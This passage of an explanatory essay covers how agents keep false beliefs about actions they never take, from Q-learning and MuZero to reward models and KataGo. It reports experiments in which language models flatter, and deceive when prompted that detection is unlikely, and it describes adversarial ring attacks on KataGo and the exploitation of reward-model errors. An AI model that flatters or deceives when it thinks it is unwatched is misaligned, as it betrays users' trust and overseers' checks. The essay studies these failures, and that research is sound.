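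A little experimentation doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is honest a tenth of the time, its best-fitting θ is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so it still prefers flattery. It would have to be honest more than a quarter of the time to start preferring honesty. An agent with a separate estimate for each action would need far fewer trials. Halpern and colleagues describe a case in which even unlimited trials of both options fail. Two actions each succeed half the time, but the agent is sure that one succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, without knowing which is which. Whichever action it takes, it sees 50 per cent success, concludes that the other must be better, and switches, so it alternates between them forever.

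To test their theory, Xu and colleagues had models from six families choose repeatedly between flattery and honesty. The models could learn only from a record of their last ten choices and results. They were reliably honest when honesty usually won approval and flattery usually did not. When both usually won approval, some runs stuck with flattery, and when neither did, the models kept switching. These results fit the theory, but they also fit a much simpler rule of repeating an answer that won approval and changing one that did not. They are therefore weak evidence that the models treat honesty and flattery as opposites.

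In a second experiment, honesty earned 10, successful deception earned 100, and detected deception cost 100, so honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 45 per cent. A model that never deceives gets no evidence about this chance, so its belief about it can stay wrong indefinitely. The system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, set the models' beliefs. Models prompted to think detection very likely almost never deceived, even when the true chance was zero, while those prompted to think it very unlikely deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain.

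Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should design an AI's beliefs to make unsafe behaviour look unattractive. That safeguard seems fragile if the beliefs are false, since a model could learn the true risk of detection from another source. The experiment also doesn't establish that the prompts changed the models' beliefs. A model that keeps deceiving while being caught almost every time may just be playing the role its prompt describes. Because the models learned only within the prompt, the results also provide little evidence about errors that training leaves in a model's weights.

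### A proof that makes itself true

The most extreme version of the problem can occur without bad luck or missing data. Suppose an agent chooses by proving statements about its own program. It can prove that going left earns 5. Going right would earn 10, but let P be the statement "if I go right, I get −10".

1. If the agent proves P, it goes left, because 5 is better than −10.
2. If the agent goes left, then "I go right" is false. In classical logic a false statement implies anything, so P is true.
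3. The agent can work through both steps by reading its own source code, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

So the agent can prove P, and if its search finds this proof first, it goes left. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes such *spurious counterfactuals* as low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Unlike the delivery agent's belief about B, P is true in the logical sense, so no observation could refute it. The agent's mistake is to treat P as a prediction of what would happen if it went right. One goal of *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is to build agents that can reason about their own code without making this mistake.

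### What exploration costs

The standard way to get missing evidence is *exploration*, which means deliberately trying options that don't currently look best. In the original three-road example, a single trip down B would reduce the delivery agent's reward by 4 and correct its estimate. The agent would recover that loss on the first morning that A closed, but would never recover it if A stayed open. An agent that cares only about its reward should accept such a loss only if it expects the knowledge to be useful.

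Random exploration loses more because it keeps retrying options that the agent already understands. An agent that picks a road at random on 3 per cent of mornings takes B and C about ten times each in 1,000 trips, losing about 40 on B and 80 on C. Choosing trials for the information they provide reduces the loss. Harrison and colleagues tested two modified versions of the short-sighted pricing policy, and proved that the total expected loss of each stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. However, their seller only has to decide between two demand formulas. An agent must learn much more to value every rejected option accurately.

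Random exploration also rarely reaches options several steps away from the usual route. Suppose an agent has four actions at each step and picks one at random a tenth of the time, so that it takes any particular rejected action on 2.5 per cent of steps. It would complete a detour that needs four such actions in a row about once in every 2.6 million times it reached the starting point. The agent may therefore keep exploring and still learn almost nothing about where that detour leads.

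Developers often turn exploration off when they deploy an agent, since each trial risks a worse result for a real customer. If they have also frozen the agent's weights, a trial would not update its value estimates. When mistakes are dangerous, exploration may be unacceptable even during training. In the back-road example with γ = 0.95, finding the better road is worth at most 19 in later rewards. A 1 per cent chance of a crash with a penalty of 10,000 is an expected loss of 100, more than five times that gain. Leaving a false belief uncorrected can therefore be sensible, and some training methods are designed to assign low values to actions that the data don't cover. A simulator allows safe trials, but if its designers built it from records of trips on A, it may be as inaccurate about B as the agent's own estimate.

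### Penalising wrong beliefs directly

Another idea is to train an agent on the accuracy of its beliefs as well as its results. Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, proposes a method called *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, in which the agent keeps an explicit model of what causes what and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{ep}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

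The first term measures failure at the task. The second, *epistemic regret*, measures the gap between the effects the agent predicted for its actions and the effects it observed. The third penalises inconsistencies in the causal model, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

This would help the agent from earlier that takes A because it believes A runs through a fast tunnel. The agent earns the 10 it expects, so the first term is zero. But if it also predicts a tunnel and doesn't find one, the second term is positive and pushes it to correct its model. The method wouldn't help the original delivery agent, because its predictions about A are all correct and it never tests its predictions about B.

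Chang proves that the penalty stays above zero as long as the agent's causal model wrongly predicts the effects of interventions. But an agent can calculate that penalty only for actions it has taken. Chang's other main theorem is that the agent eventually learns the true effects of changing a variable, assuming it changes that variable repeatedly. The method could therefore help an agent learn more each time it explores, but it doesn't remove the need to explore.

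Chang's experiments test a narrower claim, that specific criticism corrects more errors than a general challenge. Chang gave language models 1,360 scenarios in which a correlation suggests an unjustified causal claim. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted the claim in 3.7 per cent of cases. It corrected 24.5 per cent of these errors when asked "Are you sure?" and 77.6 per cent when the prompt instead named the flaw in its reasoning, such as selection bias. These correction rates cover only wrong answers, which outcome-based evaluation would have caught anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed every one of its wrong answers when asked "Are you sure?", which Chang attributes to compliance, so a model may change its answer without changing its belief. Chang took the criticisms from the benchmark's answer key and acknowledges that generating them in real use remains an open problem.

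## How accurate are trained agents about the actions they do not take?

In theory, an agent can be badly and permanently wrong about the options it rejects. Most of the evidence on whether real agents are like this comes from games, where researchers can force an agent to make a move it would normally reject, or compare its predictions with a perfect simulator. An agent's accuracy about rejected actions depends a lot on the training method, and some common methods build errors about those actions into the agent's value estimates.

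### Why Q-learning overestimates

*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the basis of DQN and many other game-playing agents. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The second term is the agent's own estimate for the best action available next, so the agent learns partly from its own guesses.

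Taking the maximum biases those guesses upwards. Suppose the delivery agent comes to a junction where two roads are each worth 6, and each of its estimates is equally likely to be 5 or 7. The estimates are correct on average, but the agent uses the larger one, which is 7 three times out of four, so on average it values the junction at 6.5. With ten such roads, the largest estimate would almost always be 7.

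These errors accumulate because the inflated value of one state feeds into the estimates for the states that lead to it. If every maximum adds 0.5 and γ is 0.95, the estimates end up 0.5 × 0.95/0.05 = 9.5 too high. Raising every option by 9.5 wouldn't change the agent's choices, but uneven inflation can. For example, a turning that leads to ten roads worth 6 each would look better than one that leads to a single road worth 6.5.

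In 2010 Hado van Hasselt described *double Q-learning*, which counters the bias from taking the maximum. It keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences, and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to value it. At the junction with two roads, the first set may rank a road highest because its estimate happened to come out at 7. The second set's estimate for that road is still equally likely to be 5 or 7, so it averages 6. Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver adapted the idea to DQN in 2016. Double Q-learning still gives the agent no new information about actions it doesn't take.

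### Why some agents undervalue untried actions on purpose

An agent that can act during training usually discovers a large overestimate by trying the action. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent can't do this because it learns only from a fixed set of records, such as logs of other people's driving. If it overestimates the value of a road that those drivers never took, nothing in the records corrects the estimate, and the maximum used to update values then spreads the error to other states.

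Aviral Kumar and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with *conservative Q-learning*, which deliberately gives low values to actions that are rare or absent in the records. It adds a penalty to training that pushes the values of actions down in general and pushes the values of recorded actions back up. In a simple version, where the agent makes a single choice and keeps a separate estimate for each action, the estimate settles at

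$$\hat{Q}(a) = \bar{r}(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\bar{r}(a)$ is the average recorded reward for action a, β(a) is the action's share of the records, μ(a) is the share of the downward push aimed at it, and α is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the drivers in the records took A on 90 per cent of trips, B on 2 per cent and C on 8 per cent. If the designer spreads the downward push evenly over the three roads and sets α to 0.4, the agent learns these values:

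| Road | Average reward in the records | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.25 |
| B | 6 | −0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.73 |

The agent still takes A, but it now ranks C above B. The original delivery agent made the same mistake, but this time the records contain the right value for every road. B ranks last only because drivers took it less often. Kumar and colleagues usually apply the push to actions that currently look good, which would change the numbers, but an action would still get a lower estimate for being rare in the records.

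−0.27 could be described as a value with a safety margin subtracted rather than a belief about B, and that seems to be what the designer intended. But the agent stores only this number and will act on it if A closes. The margin may still be worth having, because without it an overestimate could send the agent down a dangerous road on its first morning in service.

### Forcing an agent to take its second choice

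A direct way to test an agent's ranking is to make it take actions it would reject and see how much it loses. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play the Atari games BankHeist, RoadRunner and Freeway. Korkmaz picked a random fraction Ω of the states in a game, forced the agent to take its second-ranked action in those states, and let it play normally in the rest. Korkmaz also ran the test with the lowest-ranked action. The *performance drop* expresses the loss on a scale from 0 to 1:

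$$P(\Omega) = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score with forced actions}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

Plotting the performance drop against Ω, from 0 to 1, gives a curve. A larger area under the curve means that the forced action lowers the agent's performance more.

The test would expose the original delivery agent's false beliefs. Each forced trip on C, its second choice, lowers the score by 8, while each forced trip on B, its last choice, lowers it by 4. The lowest possible score is 2 per trip, so the performance drop rises steadily to 1 for C and to 0.5 for B, which gives areas of 0.5 and 0.25. An agent that knew the true values would have an area of 0.25 for its second choice and 0.5 for its last. So an agent that loses more from its second choice than from its last has probably ranked some of its options wrongly.

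Korkmaz compared two kinds of agent. The standard agents used a version of DQN that includes van Hasselt's correction. The *robust* agents had extra training to make them keep the same favourite action when someone slightly alters the image on the screen. Such alterations can be too small for a person to notice and still change what a standard agent does. The areas under the curves, with their standard errors, were:

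| Game | Agent | Forced second choice | Forced last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Robust | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.011 |
| BankHeist | Standard | 0.191 ± 0.04 | 0.398 ± 0.011 |
| RoadRunner | Robust | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.345 ± 0.011 |
| RoadRunner | Standard | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.393 ± 0.002 |
| Freeway | Robust | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.241 ± 0.007 |
| Freeway | Standard | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 |

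In all three games, the robust agents lost more when they took their second-ranked action than when they took their last-ranked one. Yet in normal play they scored about as well as the standard agents, so an outcome-based evaluation would have rated the two about equally. This is probably the clearest demonstration so far that a trained agent, and not just one in a thought experiment, can be wrong about the actions it rejects without this affecting its choices.

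The standard agents rank the two actions correctly by a wide margin in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway the difference is only 0.009, less than the combined standard error of about 0.012, so it hardly counts as evidence. The other two games are enough to show that an agent trained only on rewards doesn't necessarily misrank the actions it rejects.

That may seem surprising, given how little evidence an agent gets about actions it avoids. One likely reason is that agents of this kind sometimes choose at random during training, so they try every action. Another is that a neural network shares what it learns across states. An agent that often turns left in one part of a maze learns something about turning left elsewhere, even where it would normally go right. Korkmaz didn't test either explanation.

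### How robust training can scramble a ranking

Korkmaz constructs a small example with two states and three actions to show how the robust agents' errors could arise. Action 1 is best in the first state and worst in the second, action 2 is the reverse, and action 3 is second-best in both. Suppose that in each state the true values of the best, second-best and worst actions are 1, 0.22 and 0.20. The agent uses the same weights for an action in both states, so scaling them up raises its estimate of that action's value in both.

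Robust training adds a penalty that shrinks as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions grows. Scaling up the weights for actions 1 and 2 by 6 per cent and scaling down those for action 3 by 6 per cent reduces this penalty. The best action in each state then has a value of 1.06, so a small change to the input is less likely to make the agent choose a different action. But the value of the second-best action falls to 0.207 and that of the worst rises to 0.212, so the agent now ranks these two in the wrong order. If γ is 0.95 and the allowed changes to the input are small, the penalty falls by much more than the prediction errors grow, so the wrong ranking gets a better overall training score than the right one.

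The best action's value is now also too high. Korkmaz proves that in some problems an agent with linear estimates can't be both accurate and robust, but can be robust if it overestimates. Suppose two actions in some state have true values of 0.005 and 0. If an agent estimates these values accurately, a tiny change to its input could reverse their order, so it can't be robust there. An agent that rates the actions at 0.8 and 0.7 can be robust, and it still picks the better one. In the Atari games, the robust agents gave their top-rated actions higher values than the standard agents did, but earned similar scores.

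These proofs show that robust training *can* favour wrong values in simple agents, but not that it must do so in a deep network, so the evidence against the methods in use comes from the experiments. Korkmaz found the same pattern with a second robust training method and, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, with a third. In RoadRunner, agents trained with the third method lost more performance than standard agents when made to take their second choice, and less when made to take their last, although the supplement plots these results without giving numbers.

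### What repeated forcing measures

Q(s, a) is defined as the value of taking action a once and then returning to the usual policy. Korkmaz describes a test that would match this definition, in which the agent takes the rejected action in a single random state. The published curves, however, come from forcing the action many times in the same game, which measures something slightly different. An agent can usually recover from one forced action, but it may be unable to if its next action is forced too, and the loss then depends on how the two actions combine.

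Repeated forcing also takes the agent into states it would rarely visit, where its ranking may be poor even if it was right about the first forced action. So a large area under the curve could partly reflect errors far from the agent's normal path. This matters less when Ω is small, because forced actions are then rare. Korkmaz reports that in one comparison the robust agent lost more from its second choice than from its last choice at every value of Ω, which suggests that heavy forcing isn't the only cause of the misranking.

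The test is also fairly coarse. BankHeist and RoadRunner each offer 18 joystick actions, so results for the second and last leave 15 others unchecked. The area averages over all the states in a game, so an agent could be right in most of them and badly wrong in a few. The test checks the order of the values but not their size, so the agent from earlier whose learning rule put B at −30 and C at −70 would pass.

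Korkmaz concludes from these results that standard reinforcement learning is inherently capable of counterfactual reasoning, that it matches human decision-making, and that robust training destroys this ability and leaves rejected actions with random values. Three games are too few to support such broad conclusions, especially when the result in one is close to a tie. Korkmaz's experiments involve only agents, so the comparison with people rests on earlier brain-scan studies of human choices. The claim about random values doesn't fit the data well. If the values were random, the second and last choices should be about equally bad on average, but the robust agents' second choices were worse than their last choices in every game, which looks more like a systematic bias.

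### What MuZero predicts about moves it rarely makes

The Atari agents only have to estimate the value of single actions, but an agent that plans has to predict the results of whole sequences of actions, most of which it will never carry out. MuZero plans with a model it has learned, and He and colleagues measured that model's accuracy. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so a simulator could give the true result of any sequence.

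Starting from states the agents reached in their own play, the researchers tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two games. They compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence with the total the simulator gave. In all three games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to carry out. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

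A sensible agent would never choose many of those unlikely sequences, so errors about them may be harmless. He and colleagues therefore also tested how well a model could evaluate the same agent's behaviour later in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors about the agent's later, better policies. These errors matter more because a model that doesn't predict that a better policy would succeed can't help the agent find it, however long the search. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the comparison covered only five steps instead of ten.

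MuZero plays well in spite of these errors because of the separate network that guides its search. This *policy network* learns to imitate the agent's own choices. At each point in the search, MuZero examines the action with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy network gives to action a, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried that action from this point, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and it is proportional to π(a). With four actions and N at 100, an untried action gets a bonus of about 3.1 if the policy network gives all four the same probability, but only 0.13 if it gives that action a probability of 1 per cent. MuZero rescales its value estimates to lie between 0 and 1, so a bonus of 3.1 guarantees that the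 search will try the action, while 0.13 may not be enough.

The search therefore spends most of its time on actions that the agent usually takes, which are the ones the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, Jinke He and colleagues found that the model made smaller errors on the paths of a guided search than on those of an unguided one. They compare the effect of this guidance to conservative Q-learning, which also keeps an agent close to what its data cover. The model's errors about rarely taken actions seldom affect the agent's choices, so they don't show up in its score.

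When the researchers removed the guidance by treating all actions as equally likely, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. For this experiment they also replaced MuZero's value network, which normally estimates how good the end of each simulated path is, with random play inside the model. The failures therefore show how little the learned model can do by itself. MuZero with its value network but without the guidance might do better.

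With the guidance restored, planning still added only a limited amount to the policy network's performance in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and nothing in Breakout. The researchers suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by finding new plans. They caution that the results may not apply to agents whose models learn from additional signals, such as predicting the next image.

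The policy network's guidance protects an agent only while its usual actions remain good. If the environment changed so that those actions became bad, the network would still steer the search towards them, and any search of other actions would rely on predictions that are often wrong. He and colleagues did not test such a change, but it seems like a natural next experiment.

### KataGo and ring-shaped groups

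In a two-player game, an opponent can cause the shift deliberately. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned mostly by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo was excellent at judging which groups would survive, except for groups that curl around to form a closed ring. Such rings are rare in ordinary games, so the mistake had very little effect on its results.

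Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the error by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring around some of its stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

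The adversary is a weak Go player that even amateurs beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which should make a professional virtually unbeatable. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many people used it to practise and analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the error before.

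We can see the false belief directly here, because KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every move. In the games it lost, its estimate was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, then fell sharply, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

KataGo learns these estimates by predicting the results of games against itself. An estimate of 99 per cent may therefore have been more accurate for those games, where the opponent had the same blind spot, than for games against the adversary. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs are right about everything that normally happens. The one difference from the roads example is that KataGo chose moves that helped to build the rings. Its error had almost no effect because its usual opponent rarely steered the game that way and could not exploit the error.

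### Attempts to correct KataGo's error

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its training games. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against the May 2023 version even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

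Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the attack on later versions, after the developers had increased the share of ring positions to a few tenths of a per cent. They also tried a defence of their own, in which KataGo and the adversary took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the December 2023 figure at the higher search level. In each row of this table, the researchers had trained or retrained the adversary to beat that version:

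| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no training on rings | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Some adversaries had more training than others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and the higher figures for 2024 don't mean that KataGo had become worse at judging rings. But none of the defences removed the error.

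By the end of the nine-round defence, KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, losing only a few per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. Its win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 positions, so the defence had some value. To a human player, the different rings are minor variations, all about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned about each kind of ring separately, without learning the general idea that would cover them all.

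One of the new attacks exploited a different error. An adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but here a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. A plausible explanation is that the rule so rarely matters in this pattern of stones that ignoring it does not hurt KataGo's results in ordinary games. If so, the mistake is a good example of an inert false belief that nobody was looking for. It was also easier to overcome than the error about rings, because the attack weakened more quickly when KataGo searched further.

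Another possible cause was the design of KataGo's network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group will survive, and that the rule fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. Even the original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 positions. They conclude that the older network design isn't the cause. They suspect training by self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both players misjudge.

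Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates the two designs. They played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The mixed network lost 24 per cent of the games, compared with 70 per cent for a network of the older type. Both networks had learned from a million human games rather than from self-play, so the improvement must come from the design. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary to attack the new network, and retrained adversaries had defeated the earlier defences.

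KataGo has continued to improve, and its training page announced a large and very strong new network in April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer-based networks. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. His win seems unrelated to ring-shaped groups, since 信報財經新聞, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), described the deciding game as a steady contest for territory. There appears to be no published test of ring-shaped groups on the 2026 networks, so it isn't known whether a newly trained adversary could still beat them.

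## How do errors about unseen answers stay hidden in reward models?

KataGo's error about rings hardly mattered until researchers trained an adversary to search for it. Language model training often includes a similar search. People can't grade every answer a model gives during training, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. A reward model can be badly wrong about a kind of answer the language model doesn't give, but the error does no harm until training makes that kind of answer common.

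### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data are comparisons. A person, or another AI, reads a prompt x and two answers and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

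$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

For example, if the answers score 3 and 1, the model predicts that the rater will prefer the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

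This loss is 0.13 if the rater chose the answer that scores 3, and 2.13 if the rater chose the other one.

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt therefore changes neither the predictions nor the choice between those answers. Such an error could matter only if someone compared scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every training example that scores above a fixed threshold.

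Adding a constant to the scores of only *some* answers can change the ranking. Suppose raters compare short answers only with short ones, and long answers only with long ones. A reward model could add 50 to the score of every long answer and fit the data equally well, but it would then rank the worst long answer above the best short one. Zhu and colleagues' analysis implies that comparisons can determine the scores of separate answers, up to one overall constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects them all. An answer that appears in no comparison could therefore get any score without affecting how well the model fits the data.

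In practice, a reward model is a neural network that scores an unfamiliar answer by its resemblance to familiar ones. The score may be about right, but the data contains nothing to check it against.

### Why held-out comparisons miss the error

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Its *ranking accuracy* is the share of these comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. But the held-out comparisons normally come from the same source as the training data, so a kind of answer that is missing from the training data will be missing from the test too.

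Errors about rare answers are almost as hard to catch as errors about unseen ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a language model's answers cites a source that doesn't exist. Raters would put these answers last, but the reward model scores them above all others and ranks everything else correctly. Only about two in 1,000 random pairs contain one of these answers, so the reward model's ranking accuracy is 99.8 per cent.

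Zhu and colleagues prove that a low average error on the data can coexist with a high regret, however many comparisons there are. In their example, a reward model has to learn the effects of two features, F and G, from comparisons of four possible answers:

| Answer | Has F | Has G | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1 |
| 3 | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

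F lowers the reward by 1, and G raises it by 0.1. All but one of the n comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, which differ only in G. The remaining comparison, between answers 2 and 3, provides the only evidence about F. If the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, they have a 27 per cent chance of picking the worse answer here. If that happens, the reward model learns that F raises the reward, and an agent that follows it picks answer 1 or 2 instead of answer 4, losing at least 1 in reward. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

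Meanwhile, the average error on the comparisons in the data shrinks towards zero as n grows, because only one of them is between answers 2 and 3. Zhu and colleagues designed the example to be difficult, and real raters would probably compare those two answers more than once. But the example rules out any general guarantee that a reward model with a small average error is safe to optimise.

Zhu and colleagues also show how to avoid the loss in this example. Their *pessimistic* method values each option under the least favourable reward function that is still plausible given the data. It assigns low values to answers with F because only one comparison tested F. The method's regret shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Conservative Q-learning applies a similar idea to actions that are rare in an agent's records.

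### Selecting the best answer is an environment shift

A reward model's environment is the set of answers it has to score. Using its scores to select answers changes that set, so the reward model can cause its own environment to shift.

The simplest case is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the invented-sources example, the reward model picks a flawed answer whenever the sample contains one, and the probability that it does is $1 - 0.999^n$. The table also gives the average quality of the selected answer, assuming that flawed answers have quality 0 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

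| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of selecting a flawed answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

Selection helps a lot at first because the reward model is right about almost everything. Its error is the same at every n, but quality peaks at n = 31, and by n = 1,000 the selected answer is worse on average than one picked at random.

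Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the general case, measuring a reward model's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over the language model's own answers. They prove that the loss from best-of-n can be as large as $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so it can grow with n while $\varepsilon^2$ stays fixed.

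The square root comes from the case where all of the error falls on one in every n answers. If the reward model overscores each of these answers by e, the average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is $e^2/n$, so $e = \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. A sample of n answers contains at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, and the loss can then be as large as e. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average squared error of only 0.0001 allows an e of 0.1 at n = 100 and of 1 at n = 10,000.

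Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to pick from 8,192 answers that Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, gave to school maths problems. Picking with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with taking a single answer, and picking with the other three raised it by 4 to 13 per cent. In their tests of the smallest reward model, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell as n increased, as in the table above.

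### How a penalty keeps errors inert

Developers can also use the scores to train the language model itself, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the shift lasts beyond a single selection. To limit it, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The standard penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that maximises the average score minus this penalty is

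$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's final probability therefore depends on both its score and how likely it was at the start. Suppose the flawed answers start at 0.1 per cent and score 2 points more than all other answers, which have equal scores. At the optimum, their share of all answers would be:

| Penalty strength (β) | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
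| 0.5 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 75% |

With a strong penalty, the error has almost no effect. An answer that started with a probability of one in a billion would still be extremely rare even at β = 0.25, where its odds rise by a factor of about 3,000. The penalty keeps the language model close to answers it already gave, and the reward model is usually more accurate about those. Zhu and colleagues justify such penalties similarly. But the wrong score remains in the reward model, and it can start to matter if developers lower β or use the same reward model to train a different language model that gives flawed answers more often.

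The exponential in the formula makes this protection fragile. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their training runs. At that strength, overscoring an answer by 0.5 would multiply its odds by about 22,000 at the optimum, although training may stop well before that point. Huang and colleagues prefer a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, under which an answer's probability rises only in proportion to its score. With β = 0.25 in the same example, this penalty would hold the flawed answers to 0.9 per cent, though a given β is not equally strict under the two penalties.

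They built this penalty into a selection method and tested it on the same maths problems. With the smallest reward model, accuracy was about the same as for a single answer, so the method avoided the 5.6 per cent loss. With the largest reward model, the method did no better than ordinary best-of-n. The penalty applies to unusual answers whether or not the reward model has misjudged them, so it holds back good ones too.

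### Why training finds some errors and buries others

The formula for the optimum does not describe how training gets there. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for *policy gradient* methods, the usual way of training a language model on scores. A language model's probabilities come from numbers called *logits*, and a higher logit makes an answer more likely. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

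$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the model's current answers. An answer gains ground only if it scores above this average, and its own probability limits how fast. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a million and a score 1 above the average gets a push of 0.000001. One with a probability of 10 per cent and a score only 0.1 above the average gets a push of 0.01, which is 10,000 times stronger.

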